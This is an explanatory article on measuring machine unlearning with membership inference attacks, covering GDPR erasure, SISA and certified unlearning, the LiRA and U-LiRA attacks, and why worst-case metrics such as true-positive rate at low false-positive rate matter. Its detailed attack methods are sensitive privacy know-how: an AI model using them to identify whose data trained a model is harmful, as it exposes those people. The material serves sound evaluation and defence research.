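# Worst-case privacy metrics for evaluating machine unlearning with membership inference attacks

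## Deletion requests, machine unlearning and membership inference

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain examples. The main motive is privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and similar laws such as California's Consumer Privacy Act, people can ask an organisation to erase the personal data it holds about them, some of which may already have been used to train a model. To check whether unlearning worked, researchers usually run a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular example was in its training data. They disagree about how to score the attack. Its average success over everyone who asked for deletion can be low even when a few of those people remain easy to identify, and researchers dispute whether evaluators should report on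 those few, as worst-case metrics do.

### What deletion leaves behind

Article 17 of the GDPR sets out the right to erasure. People exercise it more than most other data rights, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 of those authorities looked at how 764 organisations handle requests. A person needs one of six grounds for erasure, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and the organisation can refuse for reasons that include freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. If a request succeeds, the organisation has to find and delete the records, but many organisations left back-up copies out of the deletion by default.

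Deleting a person's data from a model is harder because the model has no records to find. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until its predictions fit the examples. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) describes these parameters as a compressed representation of the training data. If a developer deletes a person's entry from the training set, the parameters don't change until someone retrains the model. Parameters can retain specific details, and researchers have recovered accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that an outsider may be able to infer who was in the training data even though the model contains no record that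 anyone could isolate. The law firm CMS notes in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* that if a developer broke the law in building a model, authorities might order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset or to retrain the model.

A developer cannot subtract one person's contribution from a trained neural network. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Machine Unlearning*. Training consists of many small updates, each starting from the parameters left by the previous ones, so once an example has influenced one update, every later update depends on it too. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters. A developer therefore cannot isolate the effect of one example by comparing two models.

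Developers can avoid this difficulty by retraining, which means removing the examples in question (the forget set) and training a new model from scratch on everything else (the retain set). The deleted data can then affect the new model only indirectly, for example through training settings that the developer tuned while the data was still there, as *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, 2024) notes. According to *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019), retraining is the only way to remove a person's data completely from many standard models. It is also expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, and nobody will spend that on every deletion request. The retrained model therefore serves mostly as a standard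 for judging unlearning methods. Because chance makes every training run different, that standard is a distribution of models rather than a single one. Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning as successful when training on an example and then unlearning it produces the same distribution of models as never training on it.

Under this standard, the unlearned model should do about as well on the forgotten examples as the retrained model would, so it need not misclassify them. A classifier that has never seen a particular photograph of a dog will often label it correctly because it has seen other dogs. An unlearned model that does much worse than the retrained model on that photograph also violates the standard, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

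### Exact, heuristic and certified unlearning

Cao and Yang introduced the concept of machine unlearning, according to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024). Their algorithm learned from a small number of sums over the training data instead of from individual examples, so deleting an example meant updating a few sums. This is an early case of exact unlearning, which by design matches a model retrained without the deleted data.

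The best-known exact method for neural networks is SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, and Aggregated training), from Bourtoule and colleagues. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the example. The developer also feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves the parameters before every new slice, so retraining can restart from the last state saved before the model saw the example. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on a dataset of house-number images 2.45 times faster, with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, it handled 39 requests only 1.36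 times faster and lost 19.45 points of top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses). Starting from an already trained network reduced that loss to about two points.

The guarantee of SISA, an exact unlearning method, holds when people choose their deletion requests without reacting to the published models, a restriction that *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) aims to remove. Exact methods also typically need a particular training procedure from the start, so they do not apply to foundation models already trained in the usual way, as *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out.

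Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and tries to get close to the retrained one with less computation. Most methods are heuristic, with no proven bound on how much of the forget set's influence remains. A developer might continue training on the retain set alone and hope that this influence fades. Another option is gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to increase the model's errors on the forget set, often while training normally on the retain set to preserve accuracy. These methods need little computation and work on large networks, but developers have to test whether they removed the data, and they use membership inference to do so.

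Certified unlearning is also approximate, but it comes with a proof. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require a bound on how well anyone could tell the resulting model from one trained without the deleted data. The bound has two parameters, ε and δ, taken from differential privacy. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that when both are zero, the requirement becomes exact unlearning. Guo and colleagues' method, which is for linear models, cancels most of the deleted example's effect with a single corrective step that the developer computes from the slope and curvature of the model's error. Random noise that the developer added during the original training hides the small effect that remains.

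The noise matters because closeness to the retrained model's parameters does not guarantee privacy. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example controls its own weight, which is non-zero if the example was in the training data and exactly zero otherwise. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight from 2 to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can still tell that the example was in the training data.

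Unlearning is easiest to certify when the mathematics of training is simple. Certified methods now exist for neural networks too, and they limit the size of gradients and parameters, then fine-tune on the retained data. However, only some approximate unlearning methods have any formal guarantee.

### The unlearning game

Researchers describe the test for heuristic methods as a game between an evaluator and an attacker. Hayes and colleagues use the following version.

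1. The evaluator draws a training set from some population of data and trains a model on it.
2. The evaluator picks a forget set out of the training set and applies the unlearning algorithm to the model.
3. The evaluator flips a fair coin. On heads, the evaluator picks an example from the forget set. On tails, the evaluator draws a fresh example from the same population, one that the model has never seen.
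4. The attacker receives this example and the unlearned model, without learning how the coin fell. The attacker knows the population, the training algorithm and the unlearning algorithm, and can use all of them to prepare a decision rule.
5. The attacker answers "unlearned" or "never seen", and the evaluator records the guess and whether it matches the coin.

The evaluator repeats this over many examples and usually many models. If the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, even the best possible attacker does no better than chance. But a weak attacker may also score 50% when the distributions differ.

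The attacker in this game gets only the unlearned model. Someone who kept a copy of the original model could compare the two. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how differences between the models' outputs can expose the data that the developer removed. This threat needs a separate test.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) sets out the ordinary membership game for models without any unlearning. This game lacks the second step, and the attacker has to answer "member" or "non-member". Testing whether a model was trained on an example calls for different evidence from testing whether it has unlearned the example. Models tend to give unusually high confidence on their training examples, so an ordinary attack treats high confidence as a sign of membership. Unlearning can instead make confidence unusually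 low. Suppose that models that were not trained on a certain dog photograph give the label "dog" a probability of about 90%, and that gradient ascent has pushed the unlearned model's probability down to 2%. An ordinary attack would answer "non-member" because the confidence is low. An attacker testing for unlearning would notice that 2% is far too low for a model that was never trained on the photograph. Hayes and colleagues call this over-unlearning, and saw it happen when an unlearning run went on for too long.

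After unlearning, an example can also belong to one of three groups (forgotten, retained or never seen), whereas the ordinary membership inference game has only two. Some published tests train a classifier to separate retained examples from unseen ones, then apply it to the forget set. This can show that forgotten examples no longer resemble retained ones, but not that they resemble unseen ones, which is what a person who asked for deletion needs. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) addresses this by training an attack to distinguish all three groups. Hayes and colleagues also tried a three-way attack, but most of their analysis compares only unlearned and never-seen examples.

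### Scoring the guesses

Most attacks give each example a score, and the attacker answers "unlearned" when the score exceeds a threshold. The table shows a hypothetical attack on 100 forgotten and 100 unseen examples at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Forgotten examples called "unlearned" | Unseen examples called "unlearned" | TPR (recall) | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 6 | 0 | 6% | 0% | 53% |
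| Strict | 20 | 5 | 20% | 5% | 57.5% |
| Middling | 60 | 40 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Loose | 85 | 75 | 85% | 75% | 55% |
| Everyone is "unlearned" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of forgotten examples that the attacker correctly calls "unlearned". The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unseen examples that the attacker wrongly calls "unlearned". Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when both groups are equally large. At the middle threshold, the attacker classifies 60 forgotten and 60 unseen examples correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

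Recall is uninformative without the FPR. The attacker in the last row reaches 100% recall by ignoring the model and always answering "unlearned". An attacker who always answers "never seen" has a recall of zero, and an evaluator who looked only at recall would conclude that unlearning had been perfect. Grimes and colleagues found that papers on unlearning nevertheless report their attacks almost exclusively as accuracy or recall. Hayes and colleagues describe a measure that counts how many forgotten examples a classifier labels as non-members. This is the complement of recall, and it is hard to interpret without also knowing how the classifier labels examples that really are unseen.

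Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each row of the table is one point on it. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, which is 0.5 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Joining the five points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one.

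In the top row, the attacker names six people and is right about all of them, even though the balanced accuracy is only 53%. How much weight to give that row depends on what one thinks a privacy test is for and on the sample size. With 100 unseen examples, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 1%, so measuring the attack at an FPR of 0.1% requires at least 1,000 unseen examples.

### One rule for everyone, or one rule for each example

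The table doesn't show where the scores come from. A population attack uses one decision rule for all examples. The simplest rule is a cut-off on the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about an example. If the loss is below the cut-off, the attacker answers "member". Grimes and colleagues found that the most common attack in the unlearning literature is only slightly more elaborate. The evaluator fits a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) to distinguish the model's losses on some forgotten examples from its losses on some unseen ones, then tests it on examples held back from the fitting.

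Using one loss cut-off for every example wrongly assumes that all examples are equally hard. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and compared the losses on single images with and without that image in the training data. Some images had a low loss even in models that had never seen them. Others had a high loss unless the model had trained on them, and a few remained hard even then. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that an easy image was in the training data but strong evidence that an unusual one was, and a single cut-off cannot account for both.

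A per-example attack builds a separate rule for each example. The attacker trains shadow models, which are stand-ins for the target model, some with the example in their training data and some without it, to learn how models behave on that example in each case. Early attacks also used shadow models but were not per-example, because they pooled the models' outputs across all examples to train one classifier.

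### How LiRA and U-LiRA work

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), from Carlini and colleagues, is the standard per-example attack. For each example, it chooses between two hypotheses: the target model comes from the distribution of models trained on that example, or from the distribution of models trained without it. The attacker divides the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second and answers "member" when the ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this test catches the most members at any given FPR.

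Nobody can compute these probabilities for entire neural networks, so LiRA simplifies twice. It replaces the model with a single number, the model's confidence p in the correct label. And it assumes that this number, after rescaling, follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, which a mean and a variance describe completely. The rescaling is necessary because raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1. The attacker takes the logit:

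φ(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The logit transform maps a confidence of 0.9 to 2.2, 0.99 to 4.6 and 0.999 to 6.9. This makes differences between confidences near 1 easier to see. Carlini and colleagues found that the logits are approximately Gaussian.

The attack then runs like this. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples of data, half of them with the target example ("in" models) and half without it ("out" models), and records the logit that each gives the example. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the "in" logits, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the "out" logits. Finally the attacker queries the target model once and computes

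Λ = N(φ(p); μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ(p); μ_out, σ²_out)

where N stands for the height of the bell curve at the observed logit. A large Λ points to membership. The same shadow models can serve for every example in a dataset, provided that each example appears in half of their training sets.

U-LiRA, the version for unlearning by Hayes and colleagues, changes the "in" models. The attacker trains each one with the example and then runs the unlearning algorithm on it, so the first Gaussian describes models that have learned and unlearned the example. The second describes models that were never trained on it. The attacker divides the height of the first Gaussian by the sum of both heights to get a probability, and answers that the example was in the training data if the result is above one half. Ideal unlearning would leave this probability at one half for every forgotten example. In experiments on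 images, Hayes and colleagues unlearned examples in batches of 200 and used 128 shadow models of each kind for each image.

A made-up case shows what the per-example step adds. For a blurry photograph, never-seen models have an average logit of 2 and unlearned models an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target model has a confidence of 0.98, which is a logit of 3.9. The ratio is about 6 and the probability 86%, so the attacker answers "unlearned". For a very clear photograph, the averages are 4 and 5, with the same spread. At the same confidence of 0.98, the ratio is about 0.54 and the attacker answers "never seen". A population attack that uses only confidence must give the same answer for both photographs. The ratio can also detect over-unlearning. If unlearned models had an average logit of −3 on the blurry photograph, an observed value near −3 would also indicate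 unlearning, because the test compares how well the two bell curves fit and doesn't depend on confidence being high.

The attack described so far is "online", meaning that the attacker has to train new models for each new batch of examples. Carlini and colleagues also offer an offline version that uses only "out" models, which the attacker can train in advance. It measures how far the target model's confidence in an example exceeds that of models never trained on it. Grimes and colleagues adapted this version to unlearning because it needs only a single unlearning run, though they accept that it is the weaker attack. If the evaluator keeps the original one-sided test, unusually high confidence raises the score but unusually low confidence does not, so an over-unlearned example would pass for one the model had never seen.

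## The case for reporting worst-case leakage

Grimes and colleagues adapted LiRA to unlearning as part of a broader argument about what privacy tests should measure. They write that users without a strict privacy guarantee "will care primarily about worst-case outcomes for themselves". Accuracy and recall don't capture those outcomes because both are averages. A recall of 5% could mean that everyone in the forget set runs a 5% risk, or that the same one person in twenty is exposed every time.

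Grimes and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators use the most effective attacks they can and report the results with worst-case metrics. Researchers who base their idea of privacy on differential privacy have a further reason to agree, because a proof of differential privacy has to cover every possible training example.

### What people want from deletion

Grimes and colleagues cite no survey for their claim about users, and research on what people expect from deletion supports it only indirectly. Murillo, Kramm and colleagues interviewed 22 people for *If I press delete, it's gone* and found that some thought about deletion only in terms of the user interface, while others also considered what happens behind the interface. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) describes some chatbot users who suspect that the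 company merely hides a "deleted" conversation, and others who worry that OpenAI cannot easily remove personal data from a model it has already trained. These users doubt that deletion is complete, but that doesn't show whether they would accept a method that works for nearly everyone.

Surveys about differential privacy come closer. In *I need a better description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) asked 1,216 Americans to imagine sharing their salary or medical records. Respondents picked the kinds of disclosure that concerned them. For each, the researchers described the risk as zero, as equal to the chance of a bank account being compromised in the next year, or as higher than that. Among respondents who worried about police access, those told there was no risk had about twice the odds of sharing as those told the risk was high. Being told the risk was low made no significant difference.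 Disclosure to third parties showed the same pattern. For these two kinds of disclosure, people seem to want something close to a guarantee.

Other results from the survey fit the argument less well. Respondents who worried about hackers were more willing to share as the risk fell, with 1.9 times the odds of sharing at low risk and 3 times at no risk. The stated risk had no significant effect on those who worried that published graphs might reveal their data. Graphs are the survey's closest equivalent to a published model, since both are made from the data and can leak it to an attacker who never sees the database. Cummings and colleagues suggest that some respondents supported the research enough to share regardless, and that others would have refused at any risk.

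*To Share or Not to Share* (Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal, 2023) reports an experiment in which 311 people each made 225 decisions about sharing medical records or chat messages. Participants saw the risk of data misuse as one in some number of cases, and they refused more often when the risk was higher. People therefore respond to the size of a risk to themselves. But the participants saw only one number at a time, so the experiment could not show whether they would prefer a low average risk or a low maximum.

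In *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023) asked 56 participants to choose the privacy level for a query on other people's data, and showed some of them how the risk compared between individuals in the dataset. Everyone who saw these comparisons used them, and this group chose more consistently than the rest. There appears to be no survey of whether people who have asked for deletion would choose average or worst-case protection. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, likewise conclude that it remains unclear how unlearning research serves the needs of the people it affects.

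However, the argument doesn't need a claim about psychology. Someone who doesn't know whether they are among the exposed could reasonably want to know the average risk for people like them. For most purposes, that risk is the chance that an attacker will identify them with confidence, which attack accuracy does not measure.

### Two attacks with equal accuracy

Carlini and colleagues make this point with two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and no better than a coin flip on everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user. Attack A's accuracy is

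0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005

which is also 50.05%. Carlini and colleagues call attack B "practically useless" and attack A "exceptionally potent".

They also give attack A an AUC of about 51%, which is too high. Suppose the attack identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and ranks everyone else at random. The ROC curve then rises vertically to a TPR of 0.1% and runs straight to the top right corner, so the area under it is (0.001 + 1) / 2, or 50.05%. If the attack also identifies 0.1% of non-members with certainty, the area is 50.10%. An AUC of 51% would require exposing about 2% of members. The correction strengthens the argument, because attack B, as a simple yes-or-no guess, also has an AUC of 50.05%, so AUC distinguishes the two attacks almost as poorly as accuracy does.

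The next table gives expected values for the example with a forget set of 1,000 people and 1,000 unseen people for comparison. To reach a strict FPR, attack B has to pick at random from the people it would otherwise label "unlearned".

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 2,000 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.05% | 50.05% |
| AUC | 50.05% to 50.10% | 50.05% |
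| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.001% |
| Forgotten people identified with certainty | 1 | 0 |

An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would probably conclude that neither attack works, even though attack A leaves one person who asked for deletion with no privacy. Random guessing would get 1,000 of 2,000 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so one extra correct answer would be indistinguishable from chance.

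Even the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% differs only by a factor of two, because random guessing at that FPR correctly flags 0.1% of the forget set, as many people as attack A truly exposes. The difference grows to a factor of about 100 at an FPR of 0.001%, but measuring that rate would take at least 100,000 unseen examples. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic scales, which makes very low FPRs visible, and adding the TPR at one fixed low FPR as an optional summary.

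Whether attack A is worse depends on how harm grows with the attacker's confidence. Attack B moves the attacker's belief about each person from 50% to 50.05%, and an employer or insurer seems unlikely to act on that. If harm begins only when the attacker is fairly sure, attack A does more harm in total as well as to the person it exposes. Accuracy would be an adequate measure if harm were proportional to the shift in belief, even for small shifts.

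### False accusations and missed members

Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to missed members and wrongly flagged non-members, although the two errors do not matter equally to attackers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an attacker trying to extract training data from a model. If the attack misses a member, the attacker recovers a little less data. If it wrongly flags a non-member, the results include false data that the attacker cannot identify.

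Carlini and colleagues tested the LOSS attack, which applies a single loss cut-off to all examples, on an image classifier that was trained on half of CIFAR-10 and had 92% test accuracy. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, but it could not reliably identify members. Of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack classes as members with the most confidence, only 48% were members, slightly worse than a coin flip. The 1% with the highest losses, which it classes as non-members with the most confidence, were all non-members. The attack's TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

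The LOSS attack is useless for confidently identifying training-set members, because easy images have low losses even when the model wasn't trained on them. It is good at identifying non-members, since a model seldom has a very high loss on an image it was trained on. An attack that could confidently identify members but not non-members could have the same balanced accuracy and would be a far greater threat to privacy.

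False positives matter even more when the attacker's targets are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 have asked for deletion. An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% flags 600 of them along with 39,600 others, so only 1.5% of the people it flags are targets. An attack with a TPR of 6% and an FPR of 0.01% flags 60 of them and about 10 others, so roughly 86% are targets. The first attack has higher balanced accuracy (60% against 53%), but only the second identifies targets reliably enough to be useful.

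This asymmetry describes the attacker's interests, which can differ from those of the people the attacker identifies as members. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) imagine a man who has bought bread for years and suddenly buys almost none. An analyst concludes that he probably has diabetes, and they consider him harmed whether or not the analyst is right. By the same reasoning, a false accusation of membership can hurt someone who was never in the training data. A low FPR limits that harm too, but a metric designed around the attacker's success does not measure it.

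### The "just a few" argument

The dispute is older than machine unlearning. Dwork and Roth discuss the argument that a technique is adequate because it compromises the privacy of "just a few" participants. They first reply that the few may be outliers, for whom privacy may matter most. They also grant that the argument is "not intrinsically without merit", since society has to weigh costs against benefits, and present differential privacy as the alternative for those who reject that view.

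Dwork and Roth note that, for a single dataset, publishing a few randomly chosen rows in full achieves "just a few" privacy. If 100 rows are published from a dataset of 100,000 people, a defender of the method could point out that everyone faced the same 0.1% risk, but 100 people still lose their privacy completely.

That defence is weaker for machine learning models, which do not expose people at random. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found that the CIFAR-10 images easiest to identify as training data were mostly mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land or an aeroplane without wings. If models treat records about people in the same way, the risk falls on people with unusual records every time a developer trains a model. Dwork and Roth worry that those people may also have more to lose, but offer no evidence.

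Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, criticise a related shortcut. Differential privacy normally requires enough noise to hide any possible person, but some researchers have proposed assuming that the data come from a known distribution and adding only as much noise as typical data need. Steinke and Ullman imagine someone publishing the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19. If the average exceeds a billion dollars, readers can guess that Jeff Bezos is ill, and noise suited to ordinary employees would not prevent this.

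The second example shows that the shortcut can fail even when the assumption about the data is correct. Each of n people has d known features and one secret, all recorded as +1 or −1 and all as random as coin flips. An analyst may choose a weight for each feature. The system multiplies each person's features by the weights, adds them up, multiplies the sum by that person's secret, and publishes the total over all n people. Suppose the analyst already knows one target's features and uses them as the weights. Each of the target's features is then multiplied by itself, which gives +1, so the target contributes d times their secret. Everyone else's contributions largely cancel, leaving a random remainder of about √(nd).

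With 100 people and 10,000 features, the target contributes +10,000 or −10,000, while the remainder is typically around 1,000, so the sign of the published total reveals the secret. Noise scaled to the average case, on the order of √d, or 100, would be far too small to hide it, while noise scaled to the worst case, on the order of d, or 10,000, would stop the attack. The attack works even though the data matched the assumption perfectly, because the analyst knew more about one person than the assumption allowed.

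Steinke and Ullman conclude that an average-case guarantee amounts to an assumption about what attackers know, which later disclosures can overturn. Nobody can retract a leak the way researchers can retract a mistaken medical study. Steinke and Ullman accept that average-case definitions may suit particular applications, but they recommend keeping the privacy guarantee worst-case and making assumptions about the data when estimating how accurate a result is. They are discussing how to define privacy, not how to score attacks, but their point about outliers also applies to unlearning tests, where a method that is safe for typical people may do nothing for unusual ones.

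### Worst case over what?

"Worst case" can refer to people, attacks, thresholds, forget sets or training runs, and an evaluator can take the worst case over one of these while averaging over the others. The metric that Carlini and colleagues recommend, TPR at a low FPR, concerns the choice of threshold. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including those at which the attacker wrongly labels most non-members as members. Carlini and colleagues point out that FPRs above 50% account for more than half of the LOSS attack's AUC. Measuring TPR at an FPR of 0.1% counts only the attacker's most confident guesses.

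It still pools people, as Aerni and colleagues object. Adding well-protected people to the dataset lowers the TPR without helping anyone who is exposed. They illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes whether one particular person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. On a dataset D of |D| people, no attack can do better than

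TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

With 1,000 people, the defence adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the TPR, and with 100,000 people it adds at most 0.001 percentage points. With a large enough dataset, the defence could therefore pass a test based on TPR at a low FPR, although the named person has no privacy in either case.

Real models show the same effect less starkly. Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. When they pooled all the images, the attack identified about 4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. They also scored each image separately, using 20,000 trained models. An image's TPR is the share of models trained on it for which the attack labels it a member, and its FPR is the same share among the other models. The most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9% at an FPR of 0.1%. They studied ordinary training on one image dataset, so the experiment cannot show how large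 the gap is after unlearning.

The per-image score is also closer to what differential privacy guarantees. Differential privacy constrains the TPR and FPR computed over the randomness of training and of the attack, for every fixed choice of dataset and person. A rate pooled over people is a different quantity, even when evaluators give it the same name.

A weak attack can make any metric misleading, especially a tail metric. The LOSS attack, for example, has an accuracy of 60%, which clearly indicates leakage, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is 0%, which looks like perfect privacy even though LiRA identifies about 4% of members in a similar setting. Grimes and colleagues therefore call for strong attacks and worst-case metrics together. Even the strongest known attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, because a better one may exist. In *ImpMIA*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) object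 that the best LiRA-type attacks assume knowledge that real attackers rarely have, but they too treat TPR at a very low FPR as a stringent test.

Differential privacy goes further than any of these tests. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) explain that its guarantee holds for every dataset, even against an attacker who knows every record except one. They suggest that this guarantee may be overkill in practice, and in *Differential privacy from axioms*, Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025) call such an attacker "seemingly unrealistic". Aerni and colleagues instead look for the most exposed example in a natural dataset rather than construct the most damaging dataset possible, because people who choose heuristic defences do so on the grounds that such extreme datasets don't occur.

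Evaluating unlearning also requires choosing a forget set. Evaluators often draw it at random, as Grimes and colleagues did when they removed 1% of the training data at a time. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) consider people who adapt their requests to earlier events or act as a group. Their image experiments show that well-chosen requests can significantly change a model's behaviour. They study the effect on the model rather than privacy leakage, but their result is a reason to test non-random forget sets. A method that hides whether 200 unrelated people were in the training data might fail to do so for 200 members of one family or patients of one clinic.

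Leakage also varies between training runs. A developer usually publishes one model, and that model might expose someone whom most runs would protect. The basic guarantee of differential privacy must hold for every possible output, as Damien Desfontaines explains on the blog *Ted is writing things*. The version with δ allows a small chance of complete failure, and other variants average the privacy loss over outputs. Per-example attack rates also average over runs, so a person with a TPR of 10% may be fully exposed in one model out of ten and safe in the rest.

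Zhu and Castro Fernandez point out that reporting only the highest risk in a dataset doesn't show whether everyone shares that risk or only a vulnerable few do. They propose showing the people who choose a privacy level how the risk varies across individuals. Grimes and colleagues do something similar for unlearning. A 2023 machine unlearning competition had estimated ε separately for each forgotten example and averaged the estimates into one score, whereas Grimes and colleagues kept the whole distribution.

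## How differential privacy ties a guarantee to attack results

The competition organisers could estimate ε from attacks because differential privacy limits how well any attack can perform. If a method satisfies the definition for a given ε and δ, an attack's false-positive rate sets an upper limit on its true-positive rate. An attack that exceeds this limit proves that the real ε or δ is larger than claimed. The limit is very low when the false-positive rate is low, so a few confident, correct guesses can disprove a guarantee even when the attack's overall accuracy is consistent with it.

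### The two definitions

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure, such as a training algorithm M, and not of any single model. It compares what the procedure produces from two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models. The probabilities are over the randomness of training. D and D′ can trade places, so the limit works in both directions.

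The set S can represent any property of a model that someone might check. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model can learn this label by training on the photograph, but would hardly ever guess it otherwise. Suppose that 1% of models trained without the photograph call it a chair. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, at most 2.7% of models trained on it may do so, because e is about 2.7. A differentially private model therefore cannot memorise the label. It also cannot learn much from an unusual but correct record, which is one reason differential privacy tends to reduce accuracy.

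The allowance δ has to be far below 1/n to be useful, where n is the number of rows in the dataset. With δ = 1/n and ε = 0, the definition already permits the "just a few" method, which publishes one randomly chosen row.

Unlearning borrows the inequality but compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. Let A be the training algorithm, U the unlearning algorithm, D the training set and F the forget set. (ε, δ)-unlearning requires

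Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged, where D \ F is the retain set. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, use a variant in which the comparison model also passes through the unlearning algorithm, with an empty list of deletions. This allows the algorithm to add the same noise to both models.

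### What each definition covers

Differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones that nobody would ever collect. Definitions of unlearning vary more in which datasets and forget sets they cover. *Position* (2026), which criticises loose uses of the word "unlearning", requires the unlearned model to be close to the retrained model for all datasets and all forget sets. Huang and Canonne cover every forget set up to a maximum size. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* by Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), the report on the 2023 competition, fixes one dataset, one forget set and one training algorithm. Teams had to make a model that predicts age from faces forget some of the people in its training data. The organisers chose a definition to match this task and acknowledge that it is weaker.

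A small ε for one fixed dataset may not hold once the data changes. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) warns that an example now safe from membership inference can become vulnerable after other people's examples are removed. An evaluator who concludes that a model has unlearned someone's data, or never needed to, might have to withdraw that conclusion after the next deletion request. An attacker who can request deletions might even choose them to expose a particular person. A guarantee that covers every dataset also covers those that remain after such deletions.

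Hayes and colleagues take an intermediate position. Like Aerni and colleagues, they look for the worst-protected examples in natural datasets, and they do not let the attacker choose the training set or the forget set.

In one respect differential privacy demands more than any of these definitions of unlearning. It has to hide every person in the dataset, whereas unlearning only has to hide what the developer removed. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, use the median to show how much this matters. Suppose that a company publishes the median income of its customers, that incomes range from zero to €1 million, and that the retained incomes on either side of the median lie within €100 of it. One more customer would move this median by at most €50. In the worst possible dataset, with about half the incomes at zero and half at €1 million, one customer can move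 it by €500,000. A standard method hides the change with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is

(largest change / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise needs a standard deviation of about €4.8 million to cover the worst dataset and about €485 to cover only the retained dataset.

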